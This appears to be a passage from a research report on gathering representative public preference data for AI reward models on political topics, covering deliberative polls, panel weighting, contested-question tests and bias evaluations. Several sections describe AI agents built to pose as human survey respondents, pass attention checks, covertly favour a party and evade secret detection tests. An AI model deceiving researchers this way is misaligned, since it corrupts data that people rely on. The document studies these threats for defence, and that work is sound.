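Later in 2023, Meta and the Stanford lab used the method to ask how AI chatbots should behave. Their Community Forum on generative AI had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After deliberating, most participants thought chatbots should be allowed to use past conversations to improve their answers and to come across as human, as long as users knew.

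A person or another model would have to apply the forum's conclusions to actual answers, as with the public's rules for Anthropic's model. Two people who agree that a chatbot should be allowed to seem human could still disagree about whether it should say "I understand how you feel" to someone whose mother has just died.

In *Chain of Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Konya and colleagues, members of the US public agreed on goals for how a chatbot should respond to people asking about mental health. Mental health professionals then wrote rules for reaching those goals, and a language model used the rules to score answers. The participants didn't need to learn any psychology, because they chose only the goals.

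This division works best when people share an aim and lack only the knowledge to reach it. Few people would dispute that a chatbot should keep a suicidal user safe. On immigration, people often disagree about the aim itself, such as whether a country owes more to its low-paid workers or to refugees. An economist writing the rules would have to settle some of these disagreements, and the public might not notice.

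### What it would take to collect ratings this way

The existing polls can't serve as training data for a preference model as they are. Each person in Dallas rated 47 proposals, which makes 1,081 possible pairs, but nearly all of those pairs compare unrelated policies. Knowing that someone prefers a carbon tax to a larger army does little to help predict which of two statements about a carbon tax they would endorse.

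The organisers could add statements for participants to rate. With six statements on each of five topics, each participant would supply 75 pairs, and 523 participants would supply about 39,000, before removing ties. DeepMind trained its 2022 model on 10,434 pairs. But the new pairs would cover only five topics, while the Habermas Machine's training data covered 1,630 questions. A preference model might learn the arguments on those five topics well and still do badly on a sixth.

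The participants would also have influenced one another. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of people by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation between answers within a group. With groups of 13 and a correlation of only 0.05, the divisor is 1.6, so 523 people would provide about as much information as 327 who answered independently.

Cost is the other obstacle. In Dallas, participants had a 90-minute small-group session and a 90-minute session with experts on each of five subjects, or 15 hours per person. At the £15 an hour that DeepMind paid in 2022, that is £225 each, or about £118,000 for 526 people, not including flights, hotels, moderators or experts. DeepMind's whole study, with 3,211 participants, cost about £46,000. Meeting by video, as in 2023, removes the need for travel, and software can replace some of the moderators, but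 participants still have to spend the 15 hours.

Researchers could spend less by using informed opinions only to test a preference model trained on ordinary ratings. Participants would write an opinion and rate a set of statements, then rate the same statements again after the briefing and discussions. The researchers would give the model only the first opinion and measure how well it predicted each set of ratings. A control group would rate the statements twice without the briefing, because some people change their ratings anyway. If predictions became much worse for the briefed group but not for the control group, the model would be poor at predicting what people think after deliberation. A few hundred people would probably be enough for this test, though far too few to train a model on.

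Researchers could also use single steps from a deliberative poll. A short knowledge quiz takes little time, and the 2023 questionnaires measured participants' knowledge as well as their opinions. DeepMind's data lack such a measure, which would let researchers check whether better-informed participants prefer different statements. Participants could also ask questions of a language model that answers only from a vetted briefing, though the researchers would have to check its answers for slant too.

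### Who decides what is balanced

Whoever writes the briefing can influence the result, even if every sentence in it is true. Gilens's experiment shows how much people's opinions can depend on which fact they receive. When the ratings are used to train a preference model, a slant in one briefing could also affect everyone who later uses the resulting system.

To protect against this, deliberative polls have people on opposing sides vet the briefing text, invite experts who disagree with one another, and let participants choose the questions for them. If the 2019 briefing had favoured one party, most opinion shifts would probably have been towards that party. Republicans moved left on immigration and Democrats moved right on new benefits, which is some evidence against a simple partisan tilt.

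Deliberative polls may still tilt opinions towards the centre, because a moderator who asks everyone to consider both sides may also be suggesting that the reasonable answer lies between them. The agenda may influence participants too. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* describes the briefing materials as vetted and balanced and the experts as competing, but participants in 2023 spent their time on a list of 76 possible reforms. Such a list may suggest that the system needs reforming, however fair the arguments about each item are. All the changes in policy opinions reported in the press release were towards more reform.

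Organisers could test for steering by having two independent committees write separate briefings and giving each to a random half of the participants. If the two halves ended up with similar opinions, the choice of committee would matter little. The same test would work for preference data, and would cost much less than running a second poll.

### Whether informed people still speak for the public

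Another objection, which applies to any briefing, is that participants who have deliberated no longer represent a public that hasn't. Fishkin and colleagues want to know what the public would think under good conditions for considering an issue, and don't claim to predict public opinion. They point out that most people have little reason to study policy when their own vote is one among millions. Althaus's results also show that an ordinary poll isn't a neutral record of what people want, because some groups know more than others about which policies would serve them.

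That is a good reply if the ratings are for a system that helps an assembly write recommendations, but a weaker one if they are for a public chatbot. If the Dallas participants drifted back to their old views, a model trained on the opinions they gave that Sunday might not have represented even them a year later.

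## Online panels: who takes part, and whether a person wrote the opinion

Most preference datasets come from online panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer surveys or do small tasks for pay. Panels cost far less than gathering people for a weekend in Dallas, but their members may not share the politics of the public they are meant to represent. Since chatbots became common, researchers also can't be sure that panel members wrote their own answers.

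### Who joins

Among Community Alignment's American participants, left-leaning people outnumbered right-leaning people by about two to one. PRISM and DeepMind's 2022 dataset don't report participants' party, so readers can't calculate the skew. Participants may also follow politics much more or much less closely than the general population, even in a sample that matches it on party.

### Quotas and weights

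If a panel is known to lean left, a quota can correct the skew by closing the study to left-leaning people once they fill half the places. Weighting can also correct it, by giving each person a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel.

If 60% of a panel leans left and 40% leans right, while the public splits evenly, weighting the panel to match the public gives each left-leaning member a weight of 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83 and each right-leaning member 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25. This reduces precision slightly, making 1,000 weighted answers about as precise as 960 unweighted ones. That figure is the effective sample size, calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

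The weights correct the shares, but the 1.25 still multiplies the answers of the conservatives who joined the panel. They may be younger than other conservatives, or more comfortable online. In this invented example about raising the minimum wage, the panel's left-leaning members are typical and its right-leaning members are not:

| | Left-leaning support | Right-leaning support | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
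| Panel, unweighted | 80% | 40% | 64% |
| Panel, weighted to 50:50 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Public | 80% | 25% | 52.5% |

Weighting removes 4 of the 11.5 points of error. Adding age to the weights would help only if the panel has some older conservatives whose answers can count for more.

A developer weights a preference model by multiplying the penalty for each comparison by the rater's weight. For an opinion-conditional model, I think the shares in the table matter less than they appear to, because the model can learn how conservatives react even if they are only 40% of the raters. But it learns this from conservatives on the panel, and if they are unusually tolerant of a compromise statement, it will predict that all other conservatives are equally tolerant.

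Weighting also comes too late for group tasks, because the model has already written its statements from the group's opinions. In random groups of five from the 60:40 panel, a right-leaning member would be placed with four left-leaning people 13% of the time, compared with 6% if the panel were balanced. A quota on political leaning is therefore better for data like DeepMind's.

### Chatbots in the text box

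In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk (MTurk) to summarise a text. They estimated from keystroke records and a trained classifier that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model, according to *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026). Chatbots are well suited to summarising, so the estimate was weak evidence of how many people use them to answer surveys.

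In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 Americans about their opinions on drones and privacy. They flagged people who both copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. On the five-minute version, they flagged 83.7% of participants on MTurk and 8% on Prolific, the site that supplied participants for PRISM and OvertonBench. The 8% is four people out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 19%.

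Estimates of LLM use on Prolific also depend on what counts as evidence. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) found that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Many may have had innocent reasons, such as looking up a word.

In Xu and Malkin's survey, the flagged answers were longer than the rest (a median of 31 words, compared with 12) and more similar in meaning. Of the flagged participants, 67% correctly answered a reading question that chatbots answer easily, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that some flagged participants used a chatbot for the written answers but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying much attention.

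Pairing an opinion written by a chatbot with ratings from an inattentive person would be particularly harmful to an opinion-conditional preference model, because the ratings would have no relation to the opinion. Enough such cases would teach the model to ignore opinions.

AI help does less damage when the opinion is still the respondent's own, as when someone asks a chatbot to correct their spelling. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) therefore treats revised answers, fully generated answers and answers from agents with personas as separate cases in its test data for detectors.

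### Blocked pasting and time limits

DeepMind blocked pasting in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Xu and Malkin tried the same measure on 51 MTurk participants and estimated that at least 27.5% may still have used a language model. That is well below 83.7%, but the data had other problems. In 29.4% of responses, people answered open questions with just "yes" or "no", or with something unrelated. And 13.7% of responses arrived without keystroke data, which suggests that those participants had disabled the script that blocked pasting.

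Blocking participants from pasting text also removes the clearest sign of a copied answer. They can still read a chatbot's answer on a phone and retype it, though this saves little effort. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and screening the responses afterwards.

Time limits are even less effective at stopping people from using chatbots. A chatbot can write an opinion in seconds, so DeepMind's five-minute limit would leave plenty of time to ask for one and retype it. Discarding people who finish suspiciously fast doesn't work either. The flagged participants took longer than the others (a median of about ten minutes versus six), although the difference could be due to chance.

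Asking people not to use AI may help on some sites. None of the 50 Prolific participants who received this request were flagged, compared with four of the 50 who did not, but a difference of four people is weak evidence.

### Agents that take the whole survey

An AI agent can complete an entire survey without a person reading it. Westwood, who also led the perceived-slant study, built one to see whether standard checks would catch it (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025). The agent had a persona, including age, education, party and home state, and it remembered its earlier answers. It made ten mistakes in 6,000 trials of attention checks. When asked to explain a position on climate regulation, it wrote short opinions that fit the persona's party, with spelling that fit the persona's education.

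Attention checks still catch careless people, but passing them is no evidence that a participant is human, because an AI agent reads every word. DeepMind's consistency filter has a similar weakness, since a program that stores its first ratings can repeat them exactly.

Westwood also instructed the agent to favour one party. Its answers about the president and the next election then almost all favoured that party, but it still reported its persona's party. Weighting would make this worse, because in the 60:40 panel an agent posing as a conservative would count 1.25 times. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

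Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that an agent can complete a survey from a link much more easily than it can stay in a panel. A panel company can check identities and devices and look for odd patterns across many surveys, and Westwood did not test the agent against such defences. This seems to me a fair criticism of Westwood's use of the word "existential", though Westwood had acknowledged that an attacker would need panel accounts. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

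### How many agents there are

Researchers have since measured this on real panels. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first gave 12 tests to 211 people in person, because a test that many real people fail can't show that a respondent is an agent. They kept five, which looked for things such as unnatural typing and responses to instructions that humans couldn't see. The table gives the share of respondents who failed at least one:

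| Source | Failed |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate was not significantly different from that of the people tested in person. The other rates probably overestimate the share of agents, because a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer can also fail. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked specifically for agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They found agents in 11 to 16% of MTurk responses and in at most 1% elsewhere. They also found that differences in quality between the platforms' human respondents mattered several times more than agents or AI help.

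Gordon works for Prolific, but the independent study also ranks Prolific best. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific's own detector caught all 125 surveys that agents completed and flagged none of the 124 that humans completed. A sample of 124 people is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4%.

Detection also depends on keeping the tests secret. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues had an expert who knew their tests in full build an agent, and the final version was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 reward. That would deter anyone who wants the money, but someone who wants to change a result could get 52 such responses for about $324, plus the cost of getting the accounts.

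Using AI agents to answer surveys may also become cheaper. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents, three of which run on a home computer for the price of the electricity. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught all nine. For example, recording paste attempts caught two commercial agents every time but never caught the other seven.

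Rilla and colleagues found that written answers separated AI agents from 3,242 human participants better than timing or rating questions did. This is encouraging for political datasets, which already collect written opinions. But the study compared the average agent with the average person, on word associations about AI, so it doesn't show that a researcher could identify a single fake opinion about taxes.

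### Simulated participants

Some researchers use language models as participants on purpose, because simulated people cost almost nothing and can answer any number of questions. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, build theirs from population statistics:

1. For each survey question and country, a language model picks the traits that matter, such as education or religion. Age and gender are always included.
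2. The program lists every combination of these traits and removes implausible ones.
3. A model writes a persona for each remaining combination, then several different perspectives that such a person might have.
4. A model answers the question from each perspective, and the program averages the answers within each group and then across groups.

The method estimates a group's size by multiplying the population shares for each of its traits. If 20% of a country has a degree and 30% belongs to a religious minority, the method estimates that graduates from that minority make up 6% of the population. The true figure could be 2% if few people in the minority get to university.

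Wu and colleagues compared the results with real surveys on 28,763 pairs of countries and questions. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 when the predicted shares for each answer match the real ones. The new method scored between 0.267 and 0.287, depending on the language model, and an earlier method scored between 0.329 and 0.355. On a yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.27 is roughly the gap between a 50:50 split and an 80:20 split (or 85:15, depending on the logarithm in the formula). A typical error that large would be unacceptable in an opinion poll. The models were small (7 to 14 billion parameters for the three whose names give a size), so larger ones might do better.

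Counting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by size, which is also odd. If the personas answered as their groups do, accurate weights should improve the estimate. Wu and colleagues found larger errors in groups with more weight, which helps explain the result but raises doubts about how well the personas represent those groups.

A good match to a whole country's opinions can hide bad matches for groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equal groups, one 80% in favour of an option and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two still predicts the overall 50% correctly. A preference model that made this mistake would learn to offer each side the other's statement.

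Studies of groups or individuals find recurring faults in simulated answers. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that, on a US benchmark covering 60 demographic groups, telling a model to answer as a member of a group brought it only modestly closer to that group's opinions. In *Beyond WEIRD* (2025), simulated participants were more progressive than human ones in all three countries studied. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* warns that simulated answers can vary less than human ones. Westwood's agent, for example, never endorsed two of the statements on a questionnaire about wanting to see society in chaos, whatever its persona, probably because of its safety training.

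Simulating people is harder for preference data than for opinion polls, because a simulated conservative would have to react to a particular paragraph as a real conservative would. In the Habermas Machine comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted people's rankings less accurately than a small model trained on real rankings, which suggests how hard this is.

Simulated participants can still help prepare a study. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* describes using them to set how a questionnaire initially chooses its next question, before real people answer it. If the simulation is wrong, the survey becomes less efficient, but the model's guesses are not recorded as voters' opinions.

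### Removing the names

Publishing opinions written by real people creates a different problem, because a language model may be able to infer the writers' political alignment. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could tell Republicans from Democrats by what they write. They used 22,265 arguments by 3,511 Debate.org members who had stated their party, and comments by 1,992 Reddit users whom they labelled by their activity in a conservative or a Democratic forum. They removed the comments from those two forums before the test.

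The table gives GPT-4o's F1 scores, which combine the share of a party's members the model finds and how often it is right when it names that party. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

| What the model used | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| A single text | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| One person's texts on subjects other than politics | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| One person's texts on politics | 0.750 | 0.829 |

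For the last two rows, the model classified each text separately, and the researchers took a majority vote among its most confident classifications. The model scored 0.742 on Debate.org texts about religion alone. These users were partisans who had publicly shown their allegiance, so people with mixed or weaker views would probably be harder to classify. The researchers also gave the model only two parties to choose from.

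The study infers participants' party, which shows that deleting names and the party column doesn't keep their politics private. It doesn't infer identity, but a neighbour may recognise a participant who mentions being a school governor in a small town, particularly if the same record gives their age, religion and ethnicity.

The risk that a stranger could identify a participant grows with the number of texts that share an ID, so the long records that make Community Alignment useful to researchers also increase this risk. A team could publish the ratings and release the written opinions only to researchers who agree not to identify anyone, but outsiders then couldn't train an opinion-conditional model from the public files.

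## Deciding which questions count as contested

A preference model may learn little about political disagreement, even from a perfectly representative panel, if the questions have a correct answer or hardly anyone disputes them. DeepMind wanted questions on which reasonable, well-informed people might disagree, but it measured only whether anyone in a small group took the other side. That measure could count whether the moon landings happened as a contested question, and could miss a question that divides the country if everyone in the group happened to agree.

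Teachers face a similar problem when they decide whether to present a question as open or to teach an answer. Philosophers of education have argued since the 1970s about how to decide, and their three main tests carry over fairly well to datasets.

### Three tests from the classroom

The behavioural test counts a question as controversial if people in fact disagree about it. Bertucio's *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* (2016) credits Charles Bailey with proposing it in 1971. Researchers building a dataset can apply the test by counting answers, without judging who is being reasonable, but it admits too many questions. Tes' *How should we handle controversy in the classroom?* (2021) describes a Florida headteacher who lost his job after telling a parent that he would stay neutral on whether the Holocaust happened, on the grounds that not everyone believes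 it did. Petrovic (2016), in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy*, also asks how many people have to disagree, and DeepMind's version of the test required only one.

Under Robert Dearden's epistemic test, from 1981, a matter is controversial only if people can take opposing sides on it without either side being "contrary to reason". This excludes Holocaust denial, however many deniers there are. Michael Hand, who has defended the test since at least 2007, argues that a teacher who stays neutral whenever people disagree teaches pupils to base their beliefs on consensus instead of evidence. Similarly, a preference model trained on people's ratings of statements about whether the Earth is warming learns which answer is popular.

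The main objection to the test is that somebody has to decide what is reasonable. Dearden used "reason" to mean the knowledge and standards of proof available at the time, which is workable for questions about the far side of the moon but less so for abortion. Bertucio argues that people in moral disputes start from premises that can't be weighed against each other, so anyone who declares a moral question closed is only stating a preference, and the test becomes a count of educators' preferences. Hand answered a similar objection by saying that conscientious people have agreed on important questions in most areas of life, including what makes a moral reason good. Bertucio doubts this, given the state of the debates on abortion and euthanasia. Dearden conceded that serious people may disagree about which questions are controversial, and offered no way to settle such disagreements. Hand (2026)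 surveys the objections in *Revisited* and still defends the test.

In *When to teach for belief*, Tillson (2017) rejects Hand's two main arguments but keeps the test for what he calls momentous propositions, where a false belief has serious consequences.

Under the political test, a moral question is controversial if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as basic rights and liberties, don't settle it. Those values settle whether races should have equal rights, but not what the top rate of income tax should be. The best argument for the test is that a public body shouldn't take sides beyond the values it can expect all citizens to accept. That restraint is appealing for a company whose chatbot talks to supporters of every party. In *Reading Task* (2026), Aldridge summarises Hand's objection that a question can have a good answer even when no one's rights depend on it. For example,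 the state shouldn't force anyone to eat well, yet schools rightly encourage it. Philosophers also disagree about which values a liberal state is committed to.

The choice of test can decide whether a subject enters a dataset. Hand, in *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?*, concludes that moral objections to homosexuality are rationally indefensible, so the question is not contested under the epistemic test. Petrovic says it is not contested under the political test either. Under the behavioural test, it is contested wherever enough people object.

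### Voting age, vaccines and the death penalty

The tests give these answers for three questions:

| Question | Do people disagree? | Can reasonable people disagree? | Do public values leave it open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the voting age be 16? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Yes | No | The test doesn't apply |
| Should murderers face the death penalty? (US) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
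| Should murderers face the death penalty? (UK) | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The voting age is easy to classify as contested, because equal political rights are a public value but don't specify the age at which voting begins. Austria lowered its voting age to 16 in 2007, and evidence from there can show how young people vote, but not how much maturity a voter ought to have.

Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, so the second question fails the epistemic test. Tillson's narrower version of the test would also exclude it, because a parent who believes in the link may leave a child unprotected from disease. The political test can't replace the epistemic test, because what causes autism doesn't depend on rights and liberties.

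If researchers included the question of whether vaccines cause autism anyway, someone who believes they do would give an accurate answer a low rating. That rating would be useful for forecasting reactions, but if a developer used the preference model as a reward, the writing model would learn to tell this person that vaccines cause autism. Researchers can often still cover the subject by asking what should be done instead of what is true. For example, whether schools should require vaccination is arguably open under all three tests.

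Britain abolished the death penalty for murder in the 1960s and later accepted a European treaty that bans it in all circumstances. If that treaty counts as a statement of public values, the death penalty is settled in Britain under the political test but contested in the United States, whose constitution mentions capital crimes. Under the behavioural test it is contested in both countries, because many people in Britain still tell pollsters they want it restored. The epistemic test should give the same result in both countries, because the arguments about deterrence and wrongful convictions are the same.

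American teachers disagree about which questions are contested. Hess, in *Controversies about Controversial Issues in Democratic Education*, describes one who thought the death penalty had a clear right answer and taught it as an example of how far the United States was out of step with world opinion. Questions can also become settled over time. Hess gives the example of women's suffrage, which was once controversial in the United States but which virtually all Americans now accept. A dataset covering several countries therefore needs a dated judgement for each country about which questions are contested there.

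### Where the questions come from

Generating questions with a language model is the cheapest method, but it relies on the model to identify what people argue about. DeepMind at least started from questions its researchers had written. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) used GPT-4 to generate the topics as well as the questions for their dataset, ValueConsistency. It covers controversial and uncontroversial topics for the United States, China, Germany and Japan.

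They then checked GPT-4's labels with 562 annotators, who rated the questions labelled controversial as significantly more controversial than the others. This is better evidence than researchers' own judgment of the questions, which is all DeepMind had when it filtered its questions. But the check compared averages, so individual labels may still be wrong. The researchers also chose annotators for their languages, and someone fluent in Japanese and English may not live in Japan or follow its politics.

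Researchers can take questions from opinion surveys, which already record how people answered. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) reports that OpinionQA contains 493 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, with answers from 60 demographic groups. A team could pick only questions on which no answer has more than, say, 60% support. The survey answers would measure division far better than groups of five can. But the answers apply to Americans at the time of the survey. Pew also wrote the questions for people choosing from a list, so some would make poor prompts for a written opinion.

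Debate sites such as Debate.org contain questions that people cared enough about to argue over, and so do conversations like PRISM's, where participants chose the subject. But debate site users enjoy arguing, so a lively thread may be about something most voters never think about.

Whatever the source of the questions, the people who filter them can remove the ones that matter most. Hess asked a group of high school teachers which Supreme Court cases deserve attention, and virtually all said they didn't teach *Roe v. Wade*, although they considered it a landmark. Some feared an uproar, but more felt too strongly about abortion to teach the case fairly. Hess warns that "safe" issues may then dominate the curriculum. A research team that deletes every question likely to cause offence runs the same risk.

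### OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists

AI companies also write political questions to test their own models. OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, which come from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five prompts: a neutral one, plus a mildly slanted one and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the neutral prompt asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative prompt says the country is "being invaded" and asks why the country doesn't use the military.

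A model then grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults, including presenting political opinions as the answering model's own and amplifying the user's slant. OpenAI found that its models were least objective when answering charged liberal prompts. But the five prompts on a topic can differ in what they ask as well as in slant, which may explain some of the difference in objectivity. In one set, the neutral prompt is "Are young moms happy?", while the charged liberal one is an accusation that conservatives use family values to strip women of their rights.

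OpenAI also estimates that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because few conversations are political. If 1% of responses were about politics, up to 1% of those could show bias under the same estimate.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as writing a persuasive essay or telling a funny story. That works out at one pair per combination. Each pair asks for help from opposing sides, and a grader checks whether the two answers are equally thorough and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The companies have since replaced these models, and test conditions differed, since some models ran with their usual standing instructions and others with none.

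Comparing paired answers avoids deciding which side is right, but it assumes that both sides deserve equal help. If an accurate model were asked for evidence that vaccines cause autism, and separately for evidence that they don't, it would give a much stronger answer to the second request and fail the test. So someone must first decide which topics are contested. Anthropic counts all topics equally, but says that an ideal test might weight them by how much the public cares about each.

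OpenAI and Anthropic both use something close to the epistemic test in their rules. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Anthropic has trained Claude to avoid strong partisan stances on issues where "reasonable people can disagree", and leaves it partly to Claude to decide which issues those are.

Both sets are evaluations that don't record which answers members of the public prefer, so they couldn't be used to train a preference model of public opinion. Anthropic reports that human graders agreed with one another 85% of the time in a similar exercise, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on even-handedness. The models' greater consistency doesn't make them more accurate. Some of the human disagreement may have been political, and a preference dataset would need to record that kind of disagreement.

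### What rewording changes

Moore and colleagues built ValueConsistency to test whether language models change their answers when a question is reworded. It has 8,005 entries, counting every paraphrase and translation separately. Without the translations, it has 3,793 entries, or about 760 questions in five wordings each.

Large models gave fairly stable answers across paraphrases, related questions and translations. They were at least as consistent as the 165 human participants, although the participants answered only controversial American questions in English. Models were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. Training a model to chat seems to increase this difference between topics. The base version of Llama 3 was about 60% more consistent across related questions than the chat version.

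The paraphrases were mild, so this doesn't mean that wording hardly matters. One pair asks "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" The researchers removed the few paraphrases they found that changed the meaning. In one case, the two versions asked whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants and whether doing so is its responsibility. Someone could easily answer yes to the first and no to the second. The study also didn't test loaded wording like that of OpenAI's charged prompts.

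A tendency to say yes may explain part of the difference in consistency between topics. "Yes" meant support for the topic in 91 to 98% of the original questions on uncontroversial topics, compared with 64 to 82% on controversial ones. A respondent who said yes to everything would look almost perfectly consistent about Thanksgiving and much less consistent about euthanasia. Paraphrases of a single question don't have this problem. DeepMind's position statements could also be affected, because a participant inclined to agree with any claim can make a divided group look unanimous. Reversing half the statements, so that some people rate "We should keep the current speed limit", would help detect this.

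Translation can cause cruder errors. "Yes" meant support in 65% of the controversial American questions in English, German and Japanese, but in only 35% of the Chinese translations, which is exactly what reversed labels would produce. Reversed labels in a preference dataset would record supporters as opponents.

### Truthfulness data and political lean

Removing political questions from a dataset does not guarantee a politically neutral preference model. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained preference models only to score true statements above false ones, then tested them on politics. They used three sizes of base model and four training sets: science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, and simple true and false statements written by language models.

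For the test, GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, matched by topic and as similar as possible in style and length. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 cases, and larger models usually leaned further left. Three existing preference models, trained on ordinary human ratings, also leaned left.

The lean varied by topic. The table adds each topic's figure to the general lean in Fulay and colleagues' regression. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns may be on different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

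| Topic | Trained on truthfulness | Trained on human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

The gaps for the truth-trained models are small. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a model with a gap of 0.23 would prefer the left-leaning statement about 56% of the time.

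One explanation for the lean is that the training data inadvertently included political content. Fulay and colleagues searched for such content and found that it made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. They removed what they found before training, and the lean still appeared.

Another possible explanation is style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used words such as "not" more often, a model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing those words. To test this, the researchers trained a very simple model whose only input was short runs of words. Its lean resembled the full models' lean on the machine-written facts but not on the other three sets, so style probably explains only part of the result.

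Results from the truth-trained models give little support to the view that the facts simply favour the left. Climate change, where science bears most directly on politics, did not stand out. The strongest left lean was on labour unions and the strongest right lean was on the death penalty, and both topics depend heavily on values. The models may instead have learned associations between truth and politics from their earlier training text, a possibility Fulay and colleagues raise for politicised topics.

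The test statements could also be responsible. GPT-3.5 wrote the statements for both sides, and it may have made the left-leaning ones sound more factual. All 12 combinations used the same statements and the same family of base models, so 11 out of 12 is much weaker evidence than 11 independent results.

Another test of models trained on human ratings produced different results. Elle used seven of these models, including two that Fulay and colleagues appear to have used, to score the OpinionQA answers, then compared the scores with Americans' answers. The scores were closest to the answers of less formally educated people in the South, and poorly matched those of people with more extreme ideologies.

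Different methods may explain the contrast. Elle converts a model's scores into a percentage for each answer. Similar scores produce nearly even percentages, which resemble those of any group whose members are spread across the answers, whatever its politics. Fulay and colleagues compared the average scores of left-leaning and right-leaning statements directly, so a small but consistent gap still shows up as a lean. Repeating their test with statement pairs written by people from each party would show how much of the lean came from GPT-3.5's wording.

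## What happens to disagreement when one model is trained on everyone's ratings

Researchers can lose the disagreement by training one preference model on everyone's comparisons, even if they chose contested questions, recruited a balanced sample and kept participants from using chatbots to write their answers. The model receives the question and the text, but no information about the person who made the choice.

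### What a single score loses

Suppose statement A defends the death penalty and statement B opposes it. If half the raters always choose A and half always choose B, a model trained on all their ratings gives the two statements equal scores, as it would if the raters had no preference and picked at random.

Adding a compromise statement doesn't reveal the split. Suppose statement C reserves the death penalty for terrorist murders, supporters rank the statements A, C, B, and opponents rank them B, C, A. Each statement then wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, so all three receive the same score. A developer can't see from the scores that half the public ranks A last, half ranks B last, and nobody ranks C last. If the developer used these scores to train a chatbot, small differences in style would determine which of the three statements it learned to write.

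### How a majority's first choice can lose

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings ranks texts by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

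Suppose 60% of people rank three statements A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of people who prefer the statement in each row to the one in each column:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Majorities prefer A to both B and C, but B has the highest total because everyone prefers it to C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to equal numbers of each comparison gives scores of about 1.24 for A, 1.54 for B and 0 for C. The model would predict that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. This error occurs because one score per statement has to fit all three comparisons, and B's unanimous win over C raises its score.

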